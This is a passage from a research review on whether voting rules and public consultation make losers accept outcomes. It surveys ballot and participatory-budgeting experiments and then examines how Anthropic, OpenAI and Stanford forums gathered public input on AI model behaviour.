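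Suppose only first choices count and the town uses Borda anyway. Choosing B then lowers acceptance by 0.060. To offset this, Borda would have to seem about 0.16 fairer than plurality on a scale from 0 to 1, since each point of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378 points. That difference is more than half of the referendum's gain over the experts.

These figures are only an illustration, because they apply results from decisions with two options to a decision with three. With two options, a loser's second choice is also her last, so the 0.397 combines the disappointment of missing the best option with that of getting the worst. The Swedish experiments cannot separate the two, so they give no estimate of *s*.

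## Do people judge voting rules as the theory predicts?

Few experiments have asked people to judge one voting rule against another. Most vary what voters mark on the ballot but not how the votes are counted, so they mainly test the prediction that more expressive ballots will seem fairer. The results tend to support this prediction, with exceptions, but very few come from people who have just lost a vote.

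### Four ballots for the same questions

Hausladen and colleagues ran the most direct test online in July 2021. Their 120 participants voted on their favourite colour and on four questions about COVID-19, including vaccines and lockdowns, with five options for each COVID-19 question. They voted on everything four times, using a different ballot each time:

- Majority voting: choose one option, as on a plurality ballot.
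- Combined approval voting: approve, disapprove or stay neutral on each option.
- Range voting: score each option from 0 to 4.
- Modified Borda count: rank some or all of the options. The lowest-ranked option gets one point, the next gets two, and so on, while unranked options get none.

Participants then rated each ballot from 0 to 4 on a single statement, which began "I would comply with the result and accept it as fair" and ended "reflecting my and others' opinions".

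| Median rating (0 to 4) | Colours | COVID-19 | Consistent voters | Inconsistent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Combined approval voting | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Range voting | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Modified Borda count | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On COVID-19, majority voting's median rating was two points below those of the other ballots, as the prediction about voice implies. The four ballots have the same median on colours only because a median is a coarse measure. When the researchers compared each participant's own ratings, range voting scored higher than every other ballot on colours too, and majority voting scored lower than all the others.

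The COVID-19 ratings are more puzzling. Hausladen and colleagues report no significant difference between majority voting, with a median of 1, and combined approval voting, with a median of 3. Yet they report a significant difference between combined approval and range voting, which have the same median. This is possible. Suppose 61 people rated majority voting 1 and combined approval 3, while the other 59 rated them 4 and 2. The medians would be 1 and 3, but almost as many people would prefer majority voting as combined approval. Such an even split would be surprising, and it would weaken the claim that people dislike single-choice ballots. A mistake in the article seems at least as likely, and someone could check for one because the ratings are public.

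The article also reports conflicting results for inconsistent voters. Hausladen and colleagues write in one place that these voters rated majority voting significantly below all three other ballots, and in another that they rated it no differently from the modified Borda count. The safest finding is that both groups of voters preferred range voting to majority voting on both topics.

In this study, a consistent voter gave the top mark to the same option on all four ballots. About a third of the voting was inconsistent. Consistent voters rated range voting and the modified Borda count higher than inconsistent voters did, although the evidence is fairly weak (*p* = 0.039 and 0.023). Hausladen and colleagues suggest that detailed ballots are a burden for people who are unsure what they want. That would fit the idea that complexity offsets some of the benefit of voice. But someone who misread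 a ballot, or had grown bored by the fourth vote, would also look inconsistent.

The participants, whose average age was 25, all used the ballots in the same order, from simplest to most complex, and voted on colours first and COVID-19 second. They may therefore have seen each new ballot as an improvement on the last, and the gap between the two topics may partly reflect the order. The statement they rated also combined compliance, fairness and representation, so a person who thought a ballot was fair but would not comply with its result had no clear way to answer.

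The study did not compare ways of counting the same ballots, and the published ratings do not depend on whether anyone won or lost. Hausladen's preregistration specified 200 to 300 participants, each giving 16 further ratings after seeing the results. The published article has 120 participants and no such ratings, and it lists the effect of the outcome as a subject for future research.

Those extra ratings could have shown whether participants still preferred range voting when their favored option lost under it. The ballot changed the winner on three of the four COVID-19 questions, and on the question about intensive care, three different options won depending on the ballot. Many participants must therefore have won under one ballot and lost under another.

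### Ballots for dividing a city's budget

Other evidence comes from a mock participatory budgeting vote described in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*. In March 2023, 180 students in Zurich divided 60,000 francs among 24 projects, using six ballots in a fixed order. One ballot asked them to approve any number of projects, and another asked them to approve exactly five. Two gave them points to distribute, either 5 or 10. The last two asked them to rank five projects and then to distribute 10 points among those five.

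When the students said which ballot a city should use, they favoured the last two and put unlimited approval at the bottom, even though they had found it the easiest to use. How well a ballot captured their preferences strongly predicted their recommendation (a regression coefficient of 0.89), while ease of use made almost no difference (0.006).

This supports the prediction about voice but also narrows it. Under unlimited approval, students could mark as many projects as they liked, and they marked more than ten on average. Their most common complaint was that they could not show which projects mattered most to them. People seem to want to express priorities, which they cannot do by approving more projects.

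A larger study found almost the reverse. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, recruited about 1,800 people through an online marketplace for small tasks and gave each person only one kind of ballot. Those who approved up to five projects finished fastest and rated their ballot highest for ease and for how well it captured their preferences.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the Zurich students could compare ballots. Someone who has only ever approved projects may not notice what an approval ballot leaves out until they have ranked five. Some of the richer ballots in the larger study also took more work, such as ranking all 20 projects or dividing 100 points. Real voters normally see one ballot, so a city that switches to rankings may get less credit for it than the students' recommendations suggest. No participant in either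 study was asked which ballot was fairest.

### Two ways to count the same votes

Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Computer scientists call this the greedy rule. The method of equal shares, which a few Swiss and Polish towns have tried, divides the budget equally among the voters, and a project wins only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

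Suppose ten residents have 100,000 francs to spend. Six live in the north and want a playground and a cycle path, at 50,000 francs each. Four live in the south and want a small library for 40,000. The greedy rule funds the playground and the cycle path, which get six votes each, and the south gets nothing. Under equal shares, each resident controls 10,000 francs. The six northerners pay for the playground and have 10,000 francs left between them, which is too little for the cycle path. The four southerners pool their 40,000 francs and get the library.

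The Zurich students saw the results that each rule produced from the votes of 200 simulated residents, but not the rules' names. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fairness of the greedy result 2.99 on average and that of the equal-shares result 3.61. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* also reports that 87 percent of the students considered equal shares fairer, but that figure probably includes ties. The average ratings differ by only 0.62, so if 87 percent had rated equal shares at least one point higher, the other 13 percent would have had to rate it nearly two points lower on average.

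The researchers then split the students into three equal groups, gave each group a different explanation, and asked again. The table shows perceived fairness on a scale recentred to run from −2 to 2.

| What the explanation showed | Greedy rule: before and after | Equal shares: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| How each rule works | 0.11, then 0.16 | 0.54, then 1.03 |
| How much money went to projects each simulated voter supported | Slightly negative, then slightly positive | 0.63, then 0.80 |
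| How the money was divided between districts and topics | Near zero, then −0.31 | 0.64, then 0.97 |

These results count against the prediction that people will distrust a vote count they cannot follow. Of the students who read how the rules work, 87 percent said they understood the greedy rule well, but only 49 percent said the same of equal shares. They still thought equal shares was fairer, and the explanation widened the gap in perceived fairness. Perhaps people do not need to follow the arithmetic if they can grasp the principle, and the principle of giving everyone an equal share is easy to like.

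The bottom row shows that the greedy rule seemed less fair to students after they saw which districts and topics it had neglected. Officials therefore can't assume that transparency will help whatever rule they use.

However, the students rated how fair two different outcomes were, which is a judgment about distributive justice. They may simply have liked seeing money spread across the city, and might have been just as pleased if a mayor had spread it. To separate judgments of the rule from judgments of the outcome, researchers would have to show people the same list of winning projects and vary only the rule that supposedly produced it.

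Students thought the greedy result was fairer when it included more of the projects they had chosen. The researchers found no significant link of this kind for equal shares. People who got little from equal shares may therefore have judged it by how it treated everyone, though they had little money at stake, at most 20 francs.

Equal shares also creates losers, such as the northerners who wanted a cycle path. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) applied both rules to 35 real votes held between 2019 and 2022. Equal shares raised satisfaction for the least satisfied minority and lowered it for the more satisfied majority, and average satisfaction fell. The study calculated satisfaction from ballots and did not ask voters how they felt. But if acceptance depends mainly on outcomes, as the Swedish experiments suggest, equal shares could reduce average acceptance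 while helping the people who would otherwise get least.

### A real vote in Aarau

The Swiss city of Aarau used equal shares in 2023 to decide how to spend 50,000 francs, partly because of the Zurich results. Each voter distributed 10 points among at least three of 33 projects. Equal shares funded 17 projects instead of the 7 the greedy rule would have funded, and every district got something.

*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* reports that voters in Aarau preferred the new methods and found them fairer, including voters who did not win. Evidence of this kind is the most useful for testing the theory because these people had taken part in a real decision. But everyone in Aarau voted under the new rules, so they compared a vote they had experienced with one they had to imagine. Researchers surveyed 3,593 people before the vote and only 808 afterwards, and those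 who stayed to the end were probably more interested in the process than most. Only 1,703 people voted, in a city with 14,310 eligible voters.

The Swiss evidence is also less independent than the number of studies suggests. Evangelos Pournaras wrote the account of Aarau and co-authored both Zurich experiments. Regula Hänggli Fricker also co-authored both, as well as the experiment that comes closest to testing how losers react to different ballots.

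### Winners and losers under different ballots

Weil and Hänggli Fricker (2023), in *How innovation in participation could increase legitimacy*, asked 90 people, mostly students at the University of Fribourg, to imagine that their municipality had 100,000 francs for one of five projects. Each respondent first rated the projects, then read three randomly composed accounts of how the decision came about. The accounts varied in three ways:

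- Either the municipal executive or citizens had proposed the projects.
- The executive chose the winner alone, or citizens chose it by majority vote, by ranking the options, or by quadratic voting.
- The winner was the project the respondent liked most or the one she liked least.

Quadratic voting gives each person a budget of credits and makes each additional vote for the same option more expensive. One vote costs one credit, two votes cost four in total, and three cost nine. A voter with ten credits could give three votes to one project and one to another.

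Respondents answered eight questions about acceptance, fairness, trust and influence, which the researchers combined into one measure of legitimacy. Compared with a decision by the executive, majority voting raised this measure by 1.40 standard deviations, ranking by 1.57 and quadratic voting by 1.09. Getting the preferred project raised it by only 0.36.

| Who chose the project | Result for the respondent | Estimated legitimacy (average = 0) |
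|---|---|---|
| Executive | Least-liked project | −1.34 |
| Executive, from citizens' proposals | Least-liked project | −1.17 |
| Citizens, by ranking | Least-liked project | 0.36 |
| Citizens, by majority vote | Favourite project | 0.39 |

Losers under a ranked vote were thus about as approving as winners under a majority vote. This is the opposite of the Swedish pattern, where winning mattered far more than the procedure. The measure probably explains part of the difference, because two of the eight questions were about influence, and people who can vote will report more of it. But Weil and Hänggli Fricker found the same general pattern when they analysed each question separately. The stakes may matter too, since few people would be deeply upset if their town built parking spaces instead of a green square. Respondents who understood the exercise as participatory budgeting may also have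 thought that an executive deciding alone was breaking a promise.

The choice between ballots mattered much less than having a vote. Ranking did 0.17 better than majority voting, which could be due to chance. Quadratic voting did 0.31 worse, a statistically significant difference. This contradicts the simple version of the prediction about voice, because quadratic voting lets people show how strongly they feel. The researchers suspect that a short description left respondents confused. If so, the rule's complexity outweighed the benefit of letting people express more. Equal shares is also complicated, but the students could see its results when they judged it.

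Letting citizens propose projects had a smaller effect, 0.27 on average. Respondents whose favourite project won rated the process 0.37 higher if citizens had made the proposals. Among those who got their least-liked project, the effect was not distinguishable from zero, although Weil and Hänggli Fricker had expected the chance to propose projects to console losers.

The experiment also found no reliable sign that any ballot narrowed the gap between winners and losers. However, it was too small to provide strong evidence on this, with 242 usable ratings across eight combinations of procedure and result, about 30 for each.

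### When a minority could be badly hurt

The procedure people prefer also depends on who the decision might harm. In *Intuitive Political Theory* (2019), participants judged whether a group should decide by voting, consensus, leadership or chance. They generally favoured majority voting when members had conflicting interests or information, but favoured it much less when the group included a vulnerable minority.

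In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Bor, Mazepus and colleagues (2020) extended this work to five countries and found that support shifted from voting to consensus when a vulnerable minority was present. They call such judgements "Madisonian" after James Madison, the American founder who warned that majorities could oppress minorities. A general preference for voice or neutrality does not easily explain this pattern, because majority voting treats all voters equally whether or not one of them is vulnerable. People appear to anticipate how a procedure might affect others.

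This doesn't necessarily support voting rules that favour compromise, such as the Borda count, because consensus protects people differently. If everyone has to agree, a minority can block a decision that would ruin it. Under the Borda count, the minority can still lose if enough other people rank the harmful option highly.

A closer parallel is a supermajority rule, which requires more than a simple majority, such as two thirds of the votes. Suppose a policy would give seven people one franc each and cost three people four francs each. A simple majority would pass it, even though the group would lose five francs overall. A rule requiring eight votes out of ten would stop it. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues had people choose voting rules knowing how gains and losses would be distributed, but not what they themselves would gain or lose. On average,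 people adjusted the rule to how lopsided the gains and losses were.

This suggests that people can see the case for protecting a minority when they might end up in it. We can't tell from this whether they keep that view afterwards. A person who would have chosen the eight-vote rule in advance may resent it once she learns she is one of the seven.

### When a governing coalition changes the rules

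The people who write real voting rules usually know how the rules will affect them. In 2023 Germany's governing parties, the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, passed a reform to shrink the national parliament. Under the old law, every candidate who won a district got a seat, and other parties received extra seats to keep the result proportional. The new law fixes the total at 630, so some district winners get no seat. The conservative CDU/CSU expected to suffer most and called the reform unfair. In the 2025 election, 23 district winners got no seat, 18 of them from the CDU/CSU.

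Gschwend, Müller and Rittmann surveyed 3,433 people in March 2025, just after that election, for *What Drives Citizen Support for Electoral Reform?* A quarter saw a map of the districts whose winners did not get a seat, another quarter saw the number of such winners from each party, and the rest saw neither. If people cared about a rule's uneven effects, this information should have made them less satisfied with the reform. On a five-point scale, satisfaction changed by 0.03 for the map and 0.04 for the party figures, both indistinguishable from zero.

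Party loyalty predicted opinions better. Among people who had seen neither vignette, Social Democrat voters averaged 3.82 and Green voters 3.74, against 3.34 for CDU/CSU voters. Voters for the far-right AfD were among the most dissatisfied, although their party had lost only four district winners to the reform. Their satisfaction rose by 0.46 when they saw the party figures, perhaps because they enjoyed learning that the CDU/CSU had lost more.

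This partly fits the prediction that people object to a rule chosen by someone with a stake in it. Opposition voters had reason to suspect the governing parties' motives. But they may equally have disliked the reform because their own party told them to, or because they disliked anything the government did. Gschwend and colleagues lean towards party cues as the explanation. A proper test of the prediction would have to attribute the same reform to different sources, such as a governing party and an independent commission.

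The lack of a fairness effect is also less conclusive than it looks. The map raised by only 13 percentage points the share of people who knew that the effects differed between states, and the party figures raised the corresponding share by 9. If the information affected only those who learned from it, the results are still compatible with a drop of about 0.4 points among them. Each party's share of seats also still matched its share of votes, so people could learn about the 23 winners and reasonably see nothing unfair.

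Gschwend and colleagues also review American experiments by Biggers and Bowler that are harder to explain away. People had rated some proposals as unfair, such as a civics test for voters, but became more supportive when they heard that the proposals would help their own party. Reminding people of fairness weakened this effect but did not remove it.

### How the five predictions fared

The theory has some success in predicting which ballots people like, and much less in predicting which rules make losers accept a result.

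| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| More expressive ballots will seem fairer | Partly confirmed. People who try several ballots prefer those that show priorities, but quadratic voting did worse than majority voting. |
| A count that people cannot follow will seem less neutral | Failed for equal shares. Confusion may explain the result for quadratic voting. |
| Showing people how the count used their ballots will make losers more accepting | Untested. The Zurich explanations concerned simulated voters. |
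| People will object to a rule chosen by someone with a stake in the result | Compatible with the German survey, but so is simple party loyalty. |
| Rules that favour compromise will seem more legitimate | Unconfirmed. Ranking had no clear advantage in Fribourg, and equal shares spreads money among projects instead of finding one compromise. |

Even the partial success with ballots is only weak evidence for procedural justice theory in particular. A voter might prefer a ranked ballot because it makes her feel heard, or because she thinks it improves her chance of getting what she wants. None of these experiments separates the two explanations. Older experiments on voice tried to do so by letting people speak after a decision was final.

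The largest gap in the evidence is whether losers accept the same outcome more readily under some voting rules than others. Only the Fribourg experiment randomly assigned both the outcome and the rule, and it combined acceptance with fairness, trust and influence in its measure. A larger test could not use ballots like those of the 100 residents choosing a plan for an empty site, because each rule picks a different winner. Researchers would need ballots that produce the same winner under plurality, a runoff and the Borda count, so that they could randomly vary which rule they told losers had decided the matter. The differences may be too small for a study of 90 people to detect, since the Swedish experiments found little gain from changing how a vote or other arrangement worked.

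## What do public-input processes for AI behaviour offer people whose views lose?

The companies that develop AI models, the programs behind chatbots, write documents describing how the models should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution and trains Claude on it. Since 2023 both companies have asked members of the public for their views on such rules, and other companies have joined public forums on related questions.

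The people behind these exercises give both democratic and commercial reasons for them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) cites a growing consensus that developers should not be the only ones to decide how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) argues that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, who worked on public forums at Meta, describes public anxiety about AI as a commercial risk and expects consultation to ease it and increase adoption. Companies therefore stand to gain if people accept rules they would not have chosen.

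### Why some people have to lose

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a message to persuade one particular voter to oppose immigration. The chatbot can write it, refuse, or offer something more general. Unless instructed otherwise, it should treat similar requests in much the same way, and this behaviour is its default. Anyone who wanted a different default has lost, as some of the Gothenburg students did when their class gave its money away.

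Some default AI behaviours will leave more people on the losing side than others. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States and found strong support in both countries for measures to make AI accurate and safe. People were less enthusiastic about correcting bias in a model's answers or having it promote a vision of a better society, especially in Germany. A company that sells one model in both countries can't match both publics' preferences on such questions.

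Losing a dispute over a chatbot's default behaviour can matter less than losing one over a tax. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI distinguishes defaults, which users and developers can override, from hard rules, which they cannot. A user who finds a chatbot too formal can ask it to be less formal, but she cannot change a hard rule or what the model does for other people. If she thinks it is morally wrong for a chatbot to write erotica for anyone, changing her own settings does not address her objection.

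### A thousand Americans write a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for an AI chatbot. Anthropic's account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, is unusually open about the organisers' choices, including some they came to doubt.

A survey company recruited people to match the American population in age, gender, income and geography. The organisers admitted only those who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because people in earlier trials had often been confused and submitted irrelevant statements. Participants then used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, and participants added 1,127 of their own. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each, so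 most people can have voted on only a small part of the list.

Turning this material into a constitution took several kinds of editing:

- The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly formatted or technically infeasible, as well as those about product features. This left 275.
- Polis had identified two groups of participants with different opinions. The organisers kept only statements that passed a threshold of agreement in both groups.
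- They merged similar statements. Three about racism and discrimination, for example, became a single principle.
- They reworded the results to suit Anthropic's training method, in which a model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle.

The requirement for agreement in both groups protects the smaller one. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300, and 90 percent of the first group but only 20 percent of the second support a statement. That is 690 people out of 1,000, yet the statement would fail if the threshold were a majority in each group. The smaller group can block a rule, though it cannot get one of its own adopted.

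Sometimes both sides lost, as when the organisers dropped two opposing statements because the groups did not agree on either. One put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. But a model still has to respond when these values conflict in a request, and its answer will then depend on its other principles and the rest of its training.

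Anthropic trained two small test models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's own, and compared their answers to survey questions with Americans' answers. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, by a small but statistically significant margin. Leaving disputed values out of a constitution therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be equally close to both sides.

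Other statements failed for different reasons. "AI should not give advice" had too little support overall. The moderators, not the other participants, rejected a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI, and the organisers acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions. They were also unsure about having removed duplicates, since keeping them would have better reflected what the majority wanted.

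Participants' votes thus influenced the text, within limits that the organisers set, but the text governed only the test model. Anthropic wrote at the time that its own employees had curated the constitution Claude relied on, and it announced no plan to replace that constitution. The two documents shared roughly half their concepts and values, so a participant might have found many of her wishes in Anthropic's version anyway.

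Anthropic published the data, the public constitution and examples of rejected statements with the reasons for rejecting them. A determined participant could have used these to find out what happened to her own statement. Anthropic does not say whether anyone sent participants the results.

### Ranking answers for OpenAI

OpenAI's collective alignment study, published in August 2025, asked people to judge answers rather than write rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their rankings in their native language.

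OpenAI chose requests on which the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. Participants ranked answers to these requests, and a model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

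The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Spec matched people's wishes. OpenAI points out that the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. This may partly explain why the model agreed with participants. Participants could not check its interpretation because they saw only requests and answers, not the Spec.

Researchers and AI models proposed changes to the Spec where the gaps were largest. They focused on preferences that many participants shared and left disagreements for future research. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. They were less likely to accept changes to rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, so people who objected to its most basic rules had the least chance of changing them.

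A participant's view could therefore lose in two ways. It was unlikely to become a proposal if most other participants disagreed with it, and OpenAI could turn the proposal down even if they agreed.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary from a vendor of AI chat software, describes two changes that participants supported but OpenAI did not adopt in that update. Participants showed substantial support for letting the model write more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because this could allow large-scale political targeting of individuals. It did clarify that the model could write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product development.

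OpenAI gave its reasons in public, but it did not ask participants about the final proposals, and it acknowledged that it might have misread what they wanted. Someone who supported tailored political content might have answered the worry about targeting, or changed her mind when she heard it, but the process had no stage for either. OpenAI does not say whether it told participants what it had decided.

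Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released two versions of the participants' criteria in *CoVal* in January 2026. The full version contains around 15,000 criteria, many of them conflicting, for 986 requests. The core version keeps at most four per request, chosen because they were highly rated and compatible with each other.

One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Among the criteria with positive average ratings, one was that the response should include relevant Islamic context, and another was that it should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The core version includes neither criterion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

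The full version helps the losers in a way the other processes mostly do not, by keeping their objections in a form that other researchers can use. But participants did not see the criteria that others had written, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. People in a minority had no chance to persuade anyone and could not find out how many others shared their view.

In a follow-up study, 685 of the original participants and 297 new people ranked new answers so researchers could test whether the criteria predicted people's preferences. In pairs of answers, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. These results don't show whether participants accepted OpenAI's decisions about the Spec.

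### Discussion without a binding result

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a slower method, in which people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their opinions. Siu (2025), the lab's associate director, reports in *Let the Public Govern AI* that two such forums with Meta brought together 1,500 people from six countries to discuss chatbots and agents. Agents are AI systems that act for a user, for example by making a purchase.

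In November 2025 the lab held a forum on AI agents with Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. *People Shaping AI*, published by Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, describes how it worked. The 503 participants came from nationally representative samples of the United States and India. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Participants talked in small groups online and asked experts questions.

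Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action. This compromise can leave fewer people on the losing side, because cautious users keep a veto over their own transactions. But someone who thinks agents should never handle money still loses. Stanford and Meta do not report in their summaries how many participants, if any, held this view.

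The forum did not vote on a rule binding on the companies. In *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), Meta presents public consultation as a way for companies to understand what people expect. Cohere's chief AI officer said the participants' views underscored the importance of areas the company already focused on. Neither Meta nor Stanford names a product rule that a company changed, or declined to change, because of the forum. Participants can read the overall findings, but they can't learn from these accounts whether any company acted on their views.

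Stanford announced another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider scope. Rose also lists several newer American initiatives, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI. These aim to influence public policy, so their participants do not choose the default behaviour of a particular company's model.

### How the three processes compare

The assessments in the table are based on the organisers' descriptions of their procedures. Neutrality and respect also depend on how people see a procedure, so those rows list only features that could affect their judgement. In these accounts, the organisers don't report how fair participants thought the process was or whether people whose views lost accepted the result.

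| | Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | OpenAI's collective alignment (2025) | Industry-wide forum (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Strong: people wrote statements and voted on other people's | Moderate: people ranked and explained, but OpenAI chose the requests | Strong: people discussed the issues and questioned experts |
| Decision control | Partial, over the constitution of a test model | None: internal reviewers decided | None: each company decides for itself |
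| Neutrality | Mixed: both opinion groups had to agree, but organisers edited the results | Weak: OpenAI chose the requests, interpreted the answers and judged the proposals | Mixed: outsiders checked the briefings, but companies choose what to use |
| Respect | Organisers published participants' own statements | People could write in their native language, but could not check how OpenAI interpreted them | Experts answered participants' questions |
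| Explanation to losers | Good: full data, and reasons with examples | Partial: public reasons for the main refusals, but no reply to individuals | Weak: no list of what companies adopted or rejected |

Collective Constitutional AI gave participants the most control, but over a model Anthropic built for an experiment. OpenAI's participants had no control, but their rankings led to changes in a document that guides widely used products. Even if someone had measured how the losers in each process reacted, comparing their reactions directly would be misleading because the two groups had different stakes.

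The earlier experiments also give little reason to expect the forum's strengths to raise acceptance much. Discussion barely raised it in the Gothenburg classes. Letting people vote raised it more, but neither OpenAI nor the forum's companies offered a binding vote.

### The users nobody asked

More than a billion people use AI, so a study of 1,000 includes at most about one user in a million. A random sample of that size can still measure opinion, usually giving a percentage to within about 3 points, whether the population is a million or a billion. But none of these samples was a random draw from the world's users. One consisted of Americans who already followed AI, another of people who could read English, and the third of residents of two countries.

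Even a perfectly representative sample would give a voice only to the people in it. Suppose 30 percent of a billion users dislike a default, and a sample of 1,000 reflects this exactly. Then 300 million people lose, of whom 300 had a say. Most research on voice is about people like those 300. The other 299,999,700 had neither the satisfaction of being asked nor any hope of influencing the decision.

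They might accept the default more readily if they knew that people like them had received a fair hearing, as Irish people on the losing side did when they read that the authorities had followed a citizens' assembly. But most Irish voters already knew about citizens' assemblies. The organisers of the AI processes do not report how many users know about theirs, and a consultation cannot make users more willing to accept a decision if they have never heard of it.

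The group-value model is also hard to apply here, because it is unclear which group a chatbot's users would want standing in. A user in Kenya may feel no more attached to an American AI company than to the maker of her phone. If so, she would learn little from the company's respect about her standing in any group she cares about.

### When the company has a stake

The company that asks for the public's views usually also interprets them, decides what to do about them and sells the resulting product. Siu warns that companies under competitive pressure often put speed and innovation ahead of users' preferences. A company is therefore more like the self-interested decision maker in Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's experiment, where giving people a voice backfired, than like a judge.

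It's hard to infer a company's motives from its decisions, though. Allowing erotica might attract some customers and drive away others. Refusing tailored political content turns away some paying users, but it may also spare the company a scandal. OpenAI's stated reason for refusing is the risk of mass manipulation, which a regulator with nothing to gain might also cite.

OpenAI says that participants judged individual answers without necessarily considering wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion, so consequential changes need further deliberation. This caution is sensible, but the study's design weakens it as an answer to people whose views lost. OpenAI could have described the wider risks to participants and asked them to rank the answers again. Because it didn't, nobody knows whether they would have agreed with its refusal.

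OpenAI adopted some changes and admitted that it had declined others, so the record does not suggest a sham consultation. But people whose views lost have only the company's word for how carefully its reviewers considered those views. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that little independent guidance exists for writing model specs, so people whose views lost also have few outside standards to appeal to.

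Siu and Rose both want public input to become a more regular part of governance. Rose says many people saw the early initiatives as "nice to have", which made it easy to keep them separate from the decisions that mattered. He suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could eventually oversee companies as well as advise them. Such oversight would give some members of the public a form of control over a company's products that none of the three processes offered, although most users would still not take part.

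### Who wrote the documents of 2026?

Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, describes it as an 84-page document meant to instil good judgement and an ethical character rather than set out a list of rules. Anthropic employees helped write it, including Joe Carlsmith, who confirms his role in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026).

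The public's role is much less clear. Anthropic reports in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that it asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. About 80 times as many people took part as in 2023, but the question was far broader. Many users said they wanted more time for life outside work, and one in Colombia was glad to have cooked with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Such answers show what people hope to gain from AI, but they do not settle how a model should treat a contested request. Nor are they evidence that the public influenced the constitution's text.

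OpenAI said in March 2026 that any employee can propose a change to its Model Spec and that a group drawn from different parts of the company approves the final version. Changes can come from public feedback, problems that staff discover, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI says that many changes since 2024 have come from the public, through feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input.

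OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. According to the company's description, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The Spec is still the only source of the highest-ranking instructions, which neither users nor developers can override.

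OpenAI therefore kept decision control, while the public could offer views through the channels OpenAI had described in March. It is unclear which of the October changes, if any, came from those views. The March account covers OpenAI's general method, so people who ranked answers in 2025 cannot learn from it whether they influenced the October text.

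## How should public input on AI behaviour be designed and tested if losers are to accept the result?

Without acceptance figures from the AI consultations, the closest evidence is an experiment on workplace policy. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 181 people in the United States vote on three proposals, then told each of them that the decisions had gone against their votes. The proposals were a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants.

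### Hearing the other side's reasons

Roughly a week before the vote, about half the participants had spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. Separately, about half the participants saw a chart of the interviewees, arranged by how strongly each seemed to support the proposal. They had to open three profiles, one each from the low, middle and high levels of support, and could hear those people describe their experiences in their own voices. They listened for six minutes on average.

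The table shows how each group compared with people who had neither the interview nor the chart, in standard deviations.

| | Chart only | Interview only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The chart clearly raised trust among people who had not given an interview. Its effect on their willingness to comply is less certain (*p* = 0.06), and the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from zero to 0.70. The interview made people feel heard but had no clear effect on trust or compliance.

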